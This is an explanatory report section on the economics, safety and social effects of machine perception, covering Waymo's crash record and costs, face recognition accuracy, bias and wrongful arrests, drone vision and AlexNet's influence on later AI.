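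A self-driving car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to predict her path, as a fatal crash in March 2018 showed. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from some 350 feet away, with ample room to stop. But the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and the employee who was supposed to supervise the car was watching a video.

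### Rare errors over billions of images

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, according to regulatory data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If they averaged 15 miles an hour, including stops, each mile took four minutes. One camera on each car, taking ten images a second, would record 2,400 images per mile, or about 80 billion across all the cars over the three months.

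| Share of images with an error | Errors in three months, per camera |
|---|---|
| 5%, roughly the human error rate on ImageNet | 4 billion |
| One in a thousand | 80 million |
| One in a million | 80,000 |
| One in a billion | 80 |

The cars had 201 collisions in that period, counting any contact, however minor. Even if a camera's software made an error in only one image in a million, at most about one error in 400 could have led to a collision.

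Tracking corrects most errors because the car sees each object many times. If the software misses a pedestrian in 5% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

In reality, software that misses a pedestrian in one image is more likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 looks so unusual, perhaps because they are carrying a large sheet of plywood, that the software misses them in 90% of images. It then misses that person in all ten images 35% of the time. Across all pedestrians, it completely misses about one in 29,000, nearly all of them unusual cases. Developers therefore gain little from lowering the error rate on ordinary pedestrians. They have to find the situations that confuse the software for seconds at a time, and a car may drive for years before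 it meets a particular one.

### The forecasts and the record

Many leaders of the industry expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, said in 2015 that he wanted his 11-year-old son never to need a driving licence | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Elon Musk said in 2015 that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla launched a small taxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
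| Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer said in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years | Almost all Lyft rides in 2021 had a human driver |
| Waymo said in 2018 that up to 20,000 new Jaguars could provide a million rides a day by about 2022 | Waymo provided a little over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |

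These forecasts were wrong by at least five to ten years. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no one in the driver's seat about 14 years after Google started the project. The total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data.

By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a recall that covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The research firm Sacra estimates that Waymo provides more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 16 per car per day. Baidu, Waymo's largest Chinese competitor, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

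Waymo's growth has slowed, however. Sacra estimates that weekly rides more than doubled during 2025, from about 200,000 to 450,000. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), and its number of cities has since grown much faster than its number of rides. Hubbard found that rides in California in September were 50% higher than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. A suspension of freeway trips caused some of the slowdown. New cities also start with few cars, so it is too early to conclude that demand is running out.

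### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, about half the expected number. A self-driving car can do less to prevent these, because the driver behind may be the one who fails to stop.

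Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, presents a version of this comparison at 56.7 million miles.

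About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the analysts divide the recorded number for human drivers by 0.68, which favours Waymo. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%, but the conclusion would be the same.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes while driving without a human. Its crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

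The results varied between cities. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but it counts only injury crashes and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive. IIHS may also understate Waymo's advantage, because many people fail to report crashes that meet the IIHS standard.

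The human average includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, as well as old cars with few safety features. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional in a new car would therefore gain less than these figures suggest. Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with taxi drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for the newest human-driven cars, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Old cars are thus unlikely to explain much of the difference.

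There is still too little evidence to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on deaths alone. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars also haven't driven much in snow.

### What the crash rates leave out

A car can break an important rule many times before anyone gets hurt. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

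Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its cities. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that this was its second freeway suspension of the year in California. It had already recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company said that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. These incidents would not affect its published safety comparison, which covers only surface streets.

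Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another recall that followed a collision at an intersection. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the instruction, and recognising a raised hand in a photograph does not test that kind of memory.

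Federal investigators are also examining Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo sent out a software update meant to prevent them. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

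Because the cars share software, an update can improve all of them within days, but a flaw also affects them all. Shared software carries the same risk in radiology. Such a flaw may be why three of the cars entered the same closure.

### Lasers and radar, or cameras alone

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps. Tesla uses cameras and no lidar, and stopped fitting radar to most of its new cars in 2021. Lidar gets distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return:

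distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar pulse reflected by a pedestrian 150 feet away returns in 0.3 millionths of a second. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar can measure speed directly and works better in fog.

Cameras don't record distance, so the software has to infer it. It can do this by comparing the views from two cameras side by side, but the error grows with the square of the distance. Tesla's neural networks also learn to infer distance from cues such as apparent size and movement.

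Musk argues that people drive using their eyes, so cameras should be enough, and that conflicting signals from different sensors can confuse the software. Cameras are also cheap, and Tesla can collect examples from millions of customers' cars. Supporters of lidar reply that people are also much better than software at interpreting what they see, and that a taxi should be safer than a person. Different sensors tend to fail in different conditions. If cameras and lidar each missed one pedestrian in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million. Some conditions, such as heavy rain, affect both, so the real benefit is smaller.

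Cost is now a weaker argument against lidar. Early units cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the Chinese manufacturer Hesai has offered a model for ordinary cars at under $200. Although a taxi needs several units, some of them more powerful, they are no longer too expensive to use.

Public data doesn't yet show which design is safer. IIHS found that only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's taxis. More sensors probably wouldn't have prevented Waymo's recent freeway problems. Its cars can measure the distance to a traffic cone very accurately, but they also have to recognize a row of cones as a lane closure.

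### What a ride costs

Sacra's revenue estimates imply that Waymo earned roughly $12 to $17 a ride in the winter of 2025–26. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo's fares in San Francisco averaged about $20, compared with about $16 at Uber and $14 at Lyft. Some passengers will evidently pay extra to ride without a driver.

Waymo does not publish its cost per ride. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion from July to September 2026, on revenue of $372 million. At 500,000 rides a week, the loss comes to about $315 a ride, but it also covers other businesses, research and expansion into new cities, so it is a poor measure of what one more ride costs.

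Suppose a human driver earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour, so each ride costs $10 in pay. Suppose also that the sensors and computers for a driverless car add $60,000 to its price and last five years. At 16 rides a day, they add about $2 to the cost of each ride. Removing the driver then saves about $8 a ride, minus the cost of remote staff, depots and cleaning.

If a company kept that $8 as profit, it would need about a billion more rides a year to cover an annual loss of $8 billion. Waymo provides around 26 million a year. The bakery had the same problem of minimum viable scale with its flour, but the market here is much larger. Uber alone handled about 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024.

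Remote help and empty driving reduce the saving. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in three months, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. That is few enough for one employee to help many cars. The empty miles are a bigger expense. Waymo drove about eight miles for every ride sold, and its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their mileage, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Possible reasons include a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparations for new areas.

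### How much is at stake?

A taxi service affects only a small part of professional driving. Heavy trucks alone employ about 2 million Americans, and they need software that can handle freeways, where Waymo has had to stop. If the technology spread to all road vehicles, though, the effects could be very large:

| United States, per year | Amount | Assumption | Rough value, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
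| Drivers' wages | about 2% of all wages | machines do all the driving at no cost | 1% |
| Road deaths | about 39,000 | 80% fewer, at $13 million each | 1.4% |
| Time spent driving | about 91 billion hours | being driven is worth $5 an hour more | 1.5% |

The $13 million is close to the value the Department of Transportation uses when it weighs the cost of safety measures. The hours come from 3.2 trillion miles of driving at an average of 35 miles an hour, and the $5 is a guess. Most of the gains would be lives saved and extra free time, which would not appear in national output. The table is also based on the assumptions that Waymo's injury results apply to deaths and that machines drive everywhere.

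Removing the driver makes taxis cheaper, but prices would have to fall to a quarter or a fifth of today's level before most people gave up driving. The average paid ride in California is 4.25 miles, so revenue of $12 to $17 per ride works out at about $3 to $4 a mile. The motoring organisation AAA puts the full cost of owning and running a new car at under 80 cents a mile.

If that happened, households could own fewer cars, and cities could put some parking spaces to other uses. People who are blind or too old to drive could travel alone. But traffic might get worse. If taxis replaced all private cars and still ran empty for 47.9% of their miles, the same trips would require about 1.9 times as much driving, unless strangers shared rides. Cheaper and easier travel would also encourage people to take more trips.

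None of this could show up in national statistics yet. Waymo currently drives about 0.007% of American miles, a distance over which average drivers would cause two or three deaths a year. Comparing cities that have large driverless fleets with similar cities that have none would give better evidence. If the service is changing transport, the cities with fleets should have falling car ownership, fewer injuries per trip and lower fares, and their taxi drivers should earn less or leave the job. Growth in driverless rides would not be enough to show this, because the passengers may just have switched from Uber.

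### Robots that handle objects

Robots that pick things up also have to perceive, plan and act. Traditional factory robots avoid most of this difficulty by repeating a fixed movement while other equipment delivers each part to exactly the same place. A robot that can find a part in a bin and adjust its grip could do much more of the work people do by hand. Americans who move freight, stock shelves and fill orders earn roughly another 2% of all wages.

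In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model that lets robots act on what they see and on instructions in ordinary language. A humanoid robot using the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

A failure rate of one in 25 would be disastrous for a taxi but may be acceptable for packing. Suppose a worker takes 20 seconds to pack a part, or 500 seconds for 25. If the robot's one failure takes two minutes to fix, the factory still saves 380 seconds of work. If the failure stops the line and someone needs ten minutes to restart it, the factory loses more time than it saves. The robot's value therefore depends on whether it detects a mistake and can try again, as well as on its speed and price.

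Jobs with many steps are harder. At 96% per step, a robot would complete a ten-step job without a mistake 66% of the time and a fifty-step job only 13%. Factories can also limit the kinds of parts, control the lighting and keep people away. In a home, the robot would have to handle wet glasses, tangled cables and objects it had never seen before, often with a child or a pet nearby. Success with car parts is good evidence that robots can take on more factory work, but little evidence of how soon one could safely clear a family's kitchen table.

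## Identifying people and targets by camera

Face recognition software is designed to identify people, whereas a driverless taxi only has to detect that a pedestrian is ahead. The software saves a modest amount of work, mostly for border officers, security guards and detectives. Its social effects may be larger, because it lets governments and shops identify passers-by on a scale that no number of staff could match.

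### One photo or a whole database

One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the picture on the passport's chip. One-to-many matching compares a photo with those of everyone in a database. In both cases a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photos of one person produce similar lists and photos of different people do not. The software scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

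One-to-many matching is harder because the software has to reject every wrong person in the database. Let *f* be the chance that photos of two different people match, and *N* the number of people in the database. If the comparisons are independent, someone who is not in the database matches at least one person with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

which is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small. With an *f* of one in a million:

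| People in the database | Chance of a false match | Average false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 12 |

Suppose a station camera compares 50,000 passengers a day with a list of 10,000 wanted people. Each passenger has a 1% chance of a false match, so the police get about 500 false alarms a day. If five wanted people also pass and the software recognises them all, only about 1% of its alarms are correct, because so few passengers are wanted. To get only one false alarm a day, the police would need a false match rate per comparison, *f*, of one in 500 million.

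The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software for the American government. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cautions that the formula relating false alarms to database size does not fit every product. Some search methods keep the false alarm rate roughly level as the database grows, so a buyer has to test the actual system.

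Detectives often search without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of faces, such as the eight most similar. If the culprit is not in the database, it still returns eight faces, all of the wrong people.

### Accuracy since 2014

In 2014 the best software that NIST tested failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) reports a miss rate below 0.2% for the best systems, with good photos and a database of 12 million people. In 2023 the French company Idemia had a miss rate of 0.12% in a database of that size, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced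 in August that it had again achieved top results. The tests differ in their photos and settings, but most of the improvement clearly came before 2019.

People are much worse at matching faces than they tend to think. In a 2014 experiment, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. A 2018 study by Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues compared software with forensic face examiners, who compare faces for courts. The best program was about as accurate as the best examiners, and one examiner combined with that program did better than two examiners together. Software therefore reached human level in a stronger sense at face matching than on ImageNet, because it was compared with trained specialists.

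These results mostly come from clear, frontal photos. A detective may have only a blurred frame from a shop camera high on a wall. According to NIST's 2018 report, poor or old photos still caused many errors.

### Errors that fall on some groups

Even with good photos, some groups get many more false matches than others. One algorithm in NIST's 2025 document wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. This was partly because the test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software had more chances to wrongly match East Asian women. After adjusting for this difference, the rate was still about 60 times as high. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women, so a gap of this size is avoidable.

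Accuracy also varies with age. One algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

NIST illustrates the effect of such differences with a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The chance of a false match is one in 100,000 for two different women and one in 10 million for two different men. If the police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they get about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men.

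According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches can become more common in a group when the training photos include too few people from it. Misses depend more on how the photos are taken, for example when dark skin is poorly lit. An operator can make the threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches, but the software then misses more people in every group.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software police used to search their national photo database. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match to reduce the gap, then reversed the decision because the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. A replacement that the government describes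 as free of bias will be available to police forces from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Borders and airports

Passport checks suit the software. The photos are good, almost every traveller is genuine, and a wrongly rejected traveller only has to see an officer. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers one-to-one matching results from March 2026. The algorithm ranked 112th on one set of border photos rejected 1.08% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a setting that accepted one in a million pairs of different people.

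US Customs and Border Protection said in 2023 that it had used face matching on more than 300 million travellers and stopped about 1,800 impostors, or one for every 167,000 travellers. If its software had rejected genuine travellers at the same rate as that 112th-placed algorithm, officers would have made 3.2 million extra checks, or about 1,800 for each impostor stopped. That is acceptable if a check takes a minute, and without the software an officer would have examined everyone.

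The time saved is worth little to the economy. If each of the 300 million travellers saved 30 seconds, the total would be 2.5 million hours, or $50 million at $20 an hour, spread over several years. Lufthansa, however, said in 2018 that it had used face recognition to board about 350 people in Los Angeles in 20 minutes, roughly half the usual time.

But a new system can also make queues longer. In October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the bloc. Two months later the airport association ACI Europe said border checks were taking up to 70% longer and some passengers were waiting three hours. Much of the extra time goes to registering people on their first visit, so later visits may be quicker. A lower error rate would not fix these delays, because they came from collecting the data and from a shortage of staff and working machines.

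### Do the police catch more criminals?

London's Metropolitan Police publishes unusually detailed figures on live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Officers made 962 arrests. If the average watchlist held 15,000 people, the software made about one false match per 5 billion comparisons. A strict matching threshold can evidently keep false alarms rare even when very few passers-by are wanted, but the figures don't include wanted people the system missed. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, but the sample is too small to measure the difference in error rates between racial groups.

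The 962 arrests are roughly 1% of those the force makes in a year. The government also points to fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Reported crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Without similar areas for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras, because crime may also have fallen elsewhere in London or moved a few streets away.

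*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compares crime trends in cities whose police had adopted face recognition with trends over the same years in cities whose police had not yet adopted it. Homicide and serious violence fell more in the adopting cities, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow.

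The comparison is weaker than an experiment because cities choose when to adopt, and a police force that buys face recognition may also be adding cameras, analysts and detectives. The reductions were largest in cities that adopted early, possibly because police need years to learn to use the software. But the early adopters also had by far the least accurate versions, which makes it more likely that something else about those cities explains part of the result.

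Other evidence is mixed. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found in 2022 that American police forces with face recognition had larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates, but they compared forces at only one point in time, so the gaps may have existed before the software. A student thesis by Gao on Chicago, where police introduced the software in 2013, linked it to fewer vehicle thefts but found no link with homicide, robbery or five other kinds of crime. Because the thesis examined eight kinds of crime, the one link could easily be chance.

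The possible economic gain is limited too. Policing costs about half a percent of American output, so even a tool that made all police work 5% cheaper would save only 0.025% of output. A real drop in homicides would be worth far more, so the quality of the crime studies matters.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. They had run a blurred image from the shop's camera through face-recognition software, which returned his old driving-licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video had then picked him out of a set of photos.

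That second step added very little, although it looked like independent confirmation. Software that searches millions of faces returns the people who look most like the culprit, so an innocent person on that list will resemble the culprit unusually closely, and a witness is likely to make the same mistake as the software. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as phone records, a fingerprint or proof of where the suspect was.

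Police have repeated the error elsewhere. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without looking for other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). A Florida man is suing several police agencies over a similar arrest (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

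CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. American police have run well over a million searches, so known wrongful arrests are rare. The true number is probably higher, because suspects often never learn that a face match led to their arrest, and some plead guilty or lack the money to sue. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

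Courts have begun to object to arrests based on face recognition alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the lawsuit, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) describes a case in Reno, Nevada, that involves a match from a private security system and depends partly on whether the city trained its officers properly.

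Stricter rules can reduce how often police use the software. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and now requires other evidence linking a suspect to the crime. BridgeDetroit reports that searches then dropped considerably. A civil-liberties advocate welcomed the drop but told the outlet that there should be no searches at all.

### Protest in China

All these errors harm people whom the software misidentifies. Accurate software can also harm people by identifying them correctly, and the best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments there buy face recognition to control unrest, and whether it works.

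ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* describes research that combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more face recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

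Measuring the effect on later protests is harder, because local governments that expect unrest buy more cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because people protest more on good days and local governments cannot control it. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* reports that good weather increased unrest less in areas that had already invested heavily in face recognition than in areas that had not.

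This supports the claim that the technology suppresses protest, but it does not isolate the software's effect. Areas that buy face recognition may also hire more police or censor more news, and censorship would reduce the number of protests recorded in a database built from news reports. The study also found that companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. Government demand for surveillance can therefore help pay for better perception software in general.

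### A famous company with modest sales

SenseTime, founded in Hong Kong in 2014, was one of the best-known companies specialising in face recognition. It lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 and 1.8 billion (about $260 million) in 2025, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. The United States had restricted its access to American technology in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which the company disputes. The losses suggest that face recognition is not an economic game changer, since such a technology should have made the companies that specialised in it rich.

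| SenseTime, million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 2,358 | 2,911 |
| Sales of computer vision | 436 | 497 |
| Profit or loss | −1,489 | +617 |
| Adjusted loss | −1,182 | −386 |

Computer vision, which includes more than face recognition, now brings in only 17% of SenseTime's sales. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Aug. 29* (2025) reports that these sales fell 14.8% in the first half of 2025. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that they rose 13.9% a year later, but most of the company's business is now generative AI. Its profit, the first since going public, came partly from a rise in the value of its investments.

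Sales are probably weak partly because good face matching has become a commodity. NIST's one-to-one test includes more than 350 algorithms, and even the one ranked 112th makes few errors, so buyers have little reason to pay much for the best. By contrast, the camera maker Hikvision, which sells equipment as well as software, earned about 12 billion yuan in 2024. Face recognition may still have a significant effect despite low sales, because cheap software makes surveillance easier to afford.

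### The argument about anonymity

Police and ministers defend the technology by pointing to its results. Britain's home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls it "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Its supporters add that an officer makes the final decision, and the Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the data of people who don't match.

Civil-liberties groups call live face recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. London's cameras scanned about 3,300 people for every arrest. Critics argue that people in public could once expect strangers not to know their names, and that losing this anonymity may discourage them from going to a protest, a clinic or a place of worship. Police have always been able to follow one suspect, but following everyone was too expensive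 until face matching became cheap and accurate.

Greater accuracy would not resolve this objection, because a system with no errors would be the most effective tool for tracking people. Removing bias between groups would not resolve it either. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on who is on the watchlist, how long the operator keeps records and who can check this. At London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaking their conditions. People will disagree about whether those arrests justified stopping 79 others whom the police had no grounds to arrest.

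A correct match can also lead to the wrong decision if the record behind it is wrong. The British government plans to use live face recognition to enforce immigration rules. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, has warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people who have a right to be in the country.

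### What the law allows in late 2026

| Place | Main rules |
|---|---|
| European Union | Police may not use live face recognition in public, with exceptions such as finding a missing person, preventing an attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime |
| England and Wales | Police may use it under general laws on privacy, data protection and human rights; the government plans a specific law |
| United States | No general federal law; some states and cities restrict it |

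The European ban took effect in February 2025 as part of the AI Act. A country must pass its own law before using an exception, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The act also bans companies from building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Searches of recorded footage remain legal. The act's detailed conditions for these searches were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027.

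In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), Britain's Home Office promises a single oversight body with powers to enforce standards. Police would have to show that live facial recognition is proportionate and that wanted people could be in the area. The government is also tripling the number of camera vans. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but asks how the rules will define "proportionate" and whether the new body will have enough money. The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November. It would cover police and some safeguarding work, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

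About 15 American states had some limit on police use of face recognition by the end of 2024. Maryland, for example, allows searches only for certain crimes and prohibits arrests based on a match alone. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law.

Some restrictions on face recognition have not lasted. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its agencies from using the technology, and Coda Story lists Boston, Portland, Oakland and Jackson among those that followed. But *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that Virginia replaced its ban on local police use after a year. After a sharp rise in homicides, New Orleans also relaxed its ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post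 later found that the city's police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the new rules did not allow this.

### Machine vision in military drones

Armed forces use related software to recognise vehicles and other objects, and most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In a 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Kateryna Bondar describes the software as an aid to human operators rather than a replacement for them. Ukraine bought around 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced that year, though use has probably spread since. Bondar reports that autonomous guidance could raise the share of missions that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, but these figures come from wartime users and developers, without a controlled comparison.

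Recognising an object does not settle whether an attack is lawful. A person in the picture may be a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender, and commanders also have to weigh the likely harm to bystanders. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and restrict the rest. Some governments prefer to rely on existing law and argue that more precise weapons could spare civilians. There is too little public evidence to show whether such weapons have done so.

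## From image recognition to general-purpose AI models

Machine perception may have mattered most through the research it led to. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are large models trained on broad data. One model can do many tasks, working with text and often images and sound. If these models grew out of image recognition, the ImageNet contest could have changed the economy even if software that labels pictures did not. Whether it did depends on a few technical links between image recognition and general-purpose models, and on whether the same advances would have come anyway.

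### Graphics chips and the 2012 contest

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network later named AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Engineers had designed such chips for video games, which, like neural network training, require many multiplications at once.

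AlexNet's effect on research is well documented. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Google bought the three researchers' company, Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI, and Nvidia's chips now train large language models. The effect on investment is harder to trace, because nobody knows how much investors would have spent without AlexNet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites private AI investment in the United States of $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, but this money came after ChatGPT.

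Even without AlexNet, researchers would probably have turned to graphics chips soon. Nvidia had made its chips easier to program for purposes other than graphics in 2007. Hinton's students were already training networks on them and had their first successes in speech recognition. DanNet, a network from a Swiss laboratory, won four image contests in 2011, though on smaller datasets. AlexNet added a clear win on ImageNet, a large public test, which may have brought the change forward by one or a few years. If speech recognition had set off the change instead, machine perception would still deserve the credit, though ImageNet wouldn't.

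### A shortcut through deep networks

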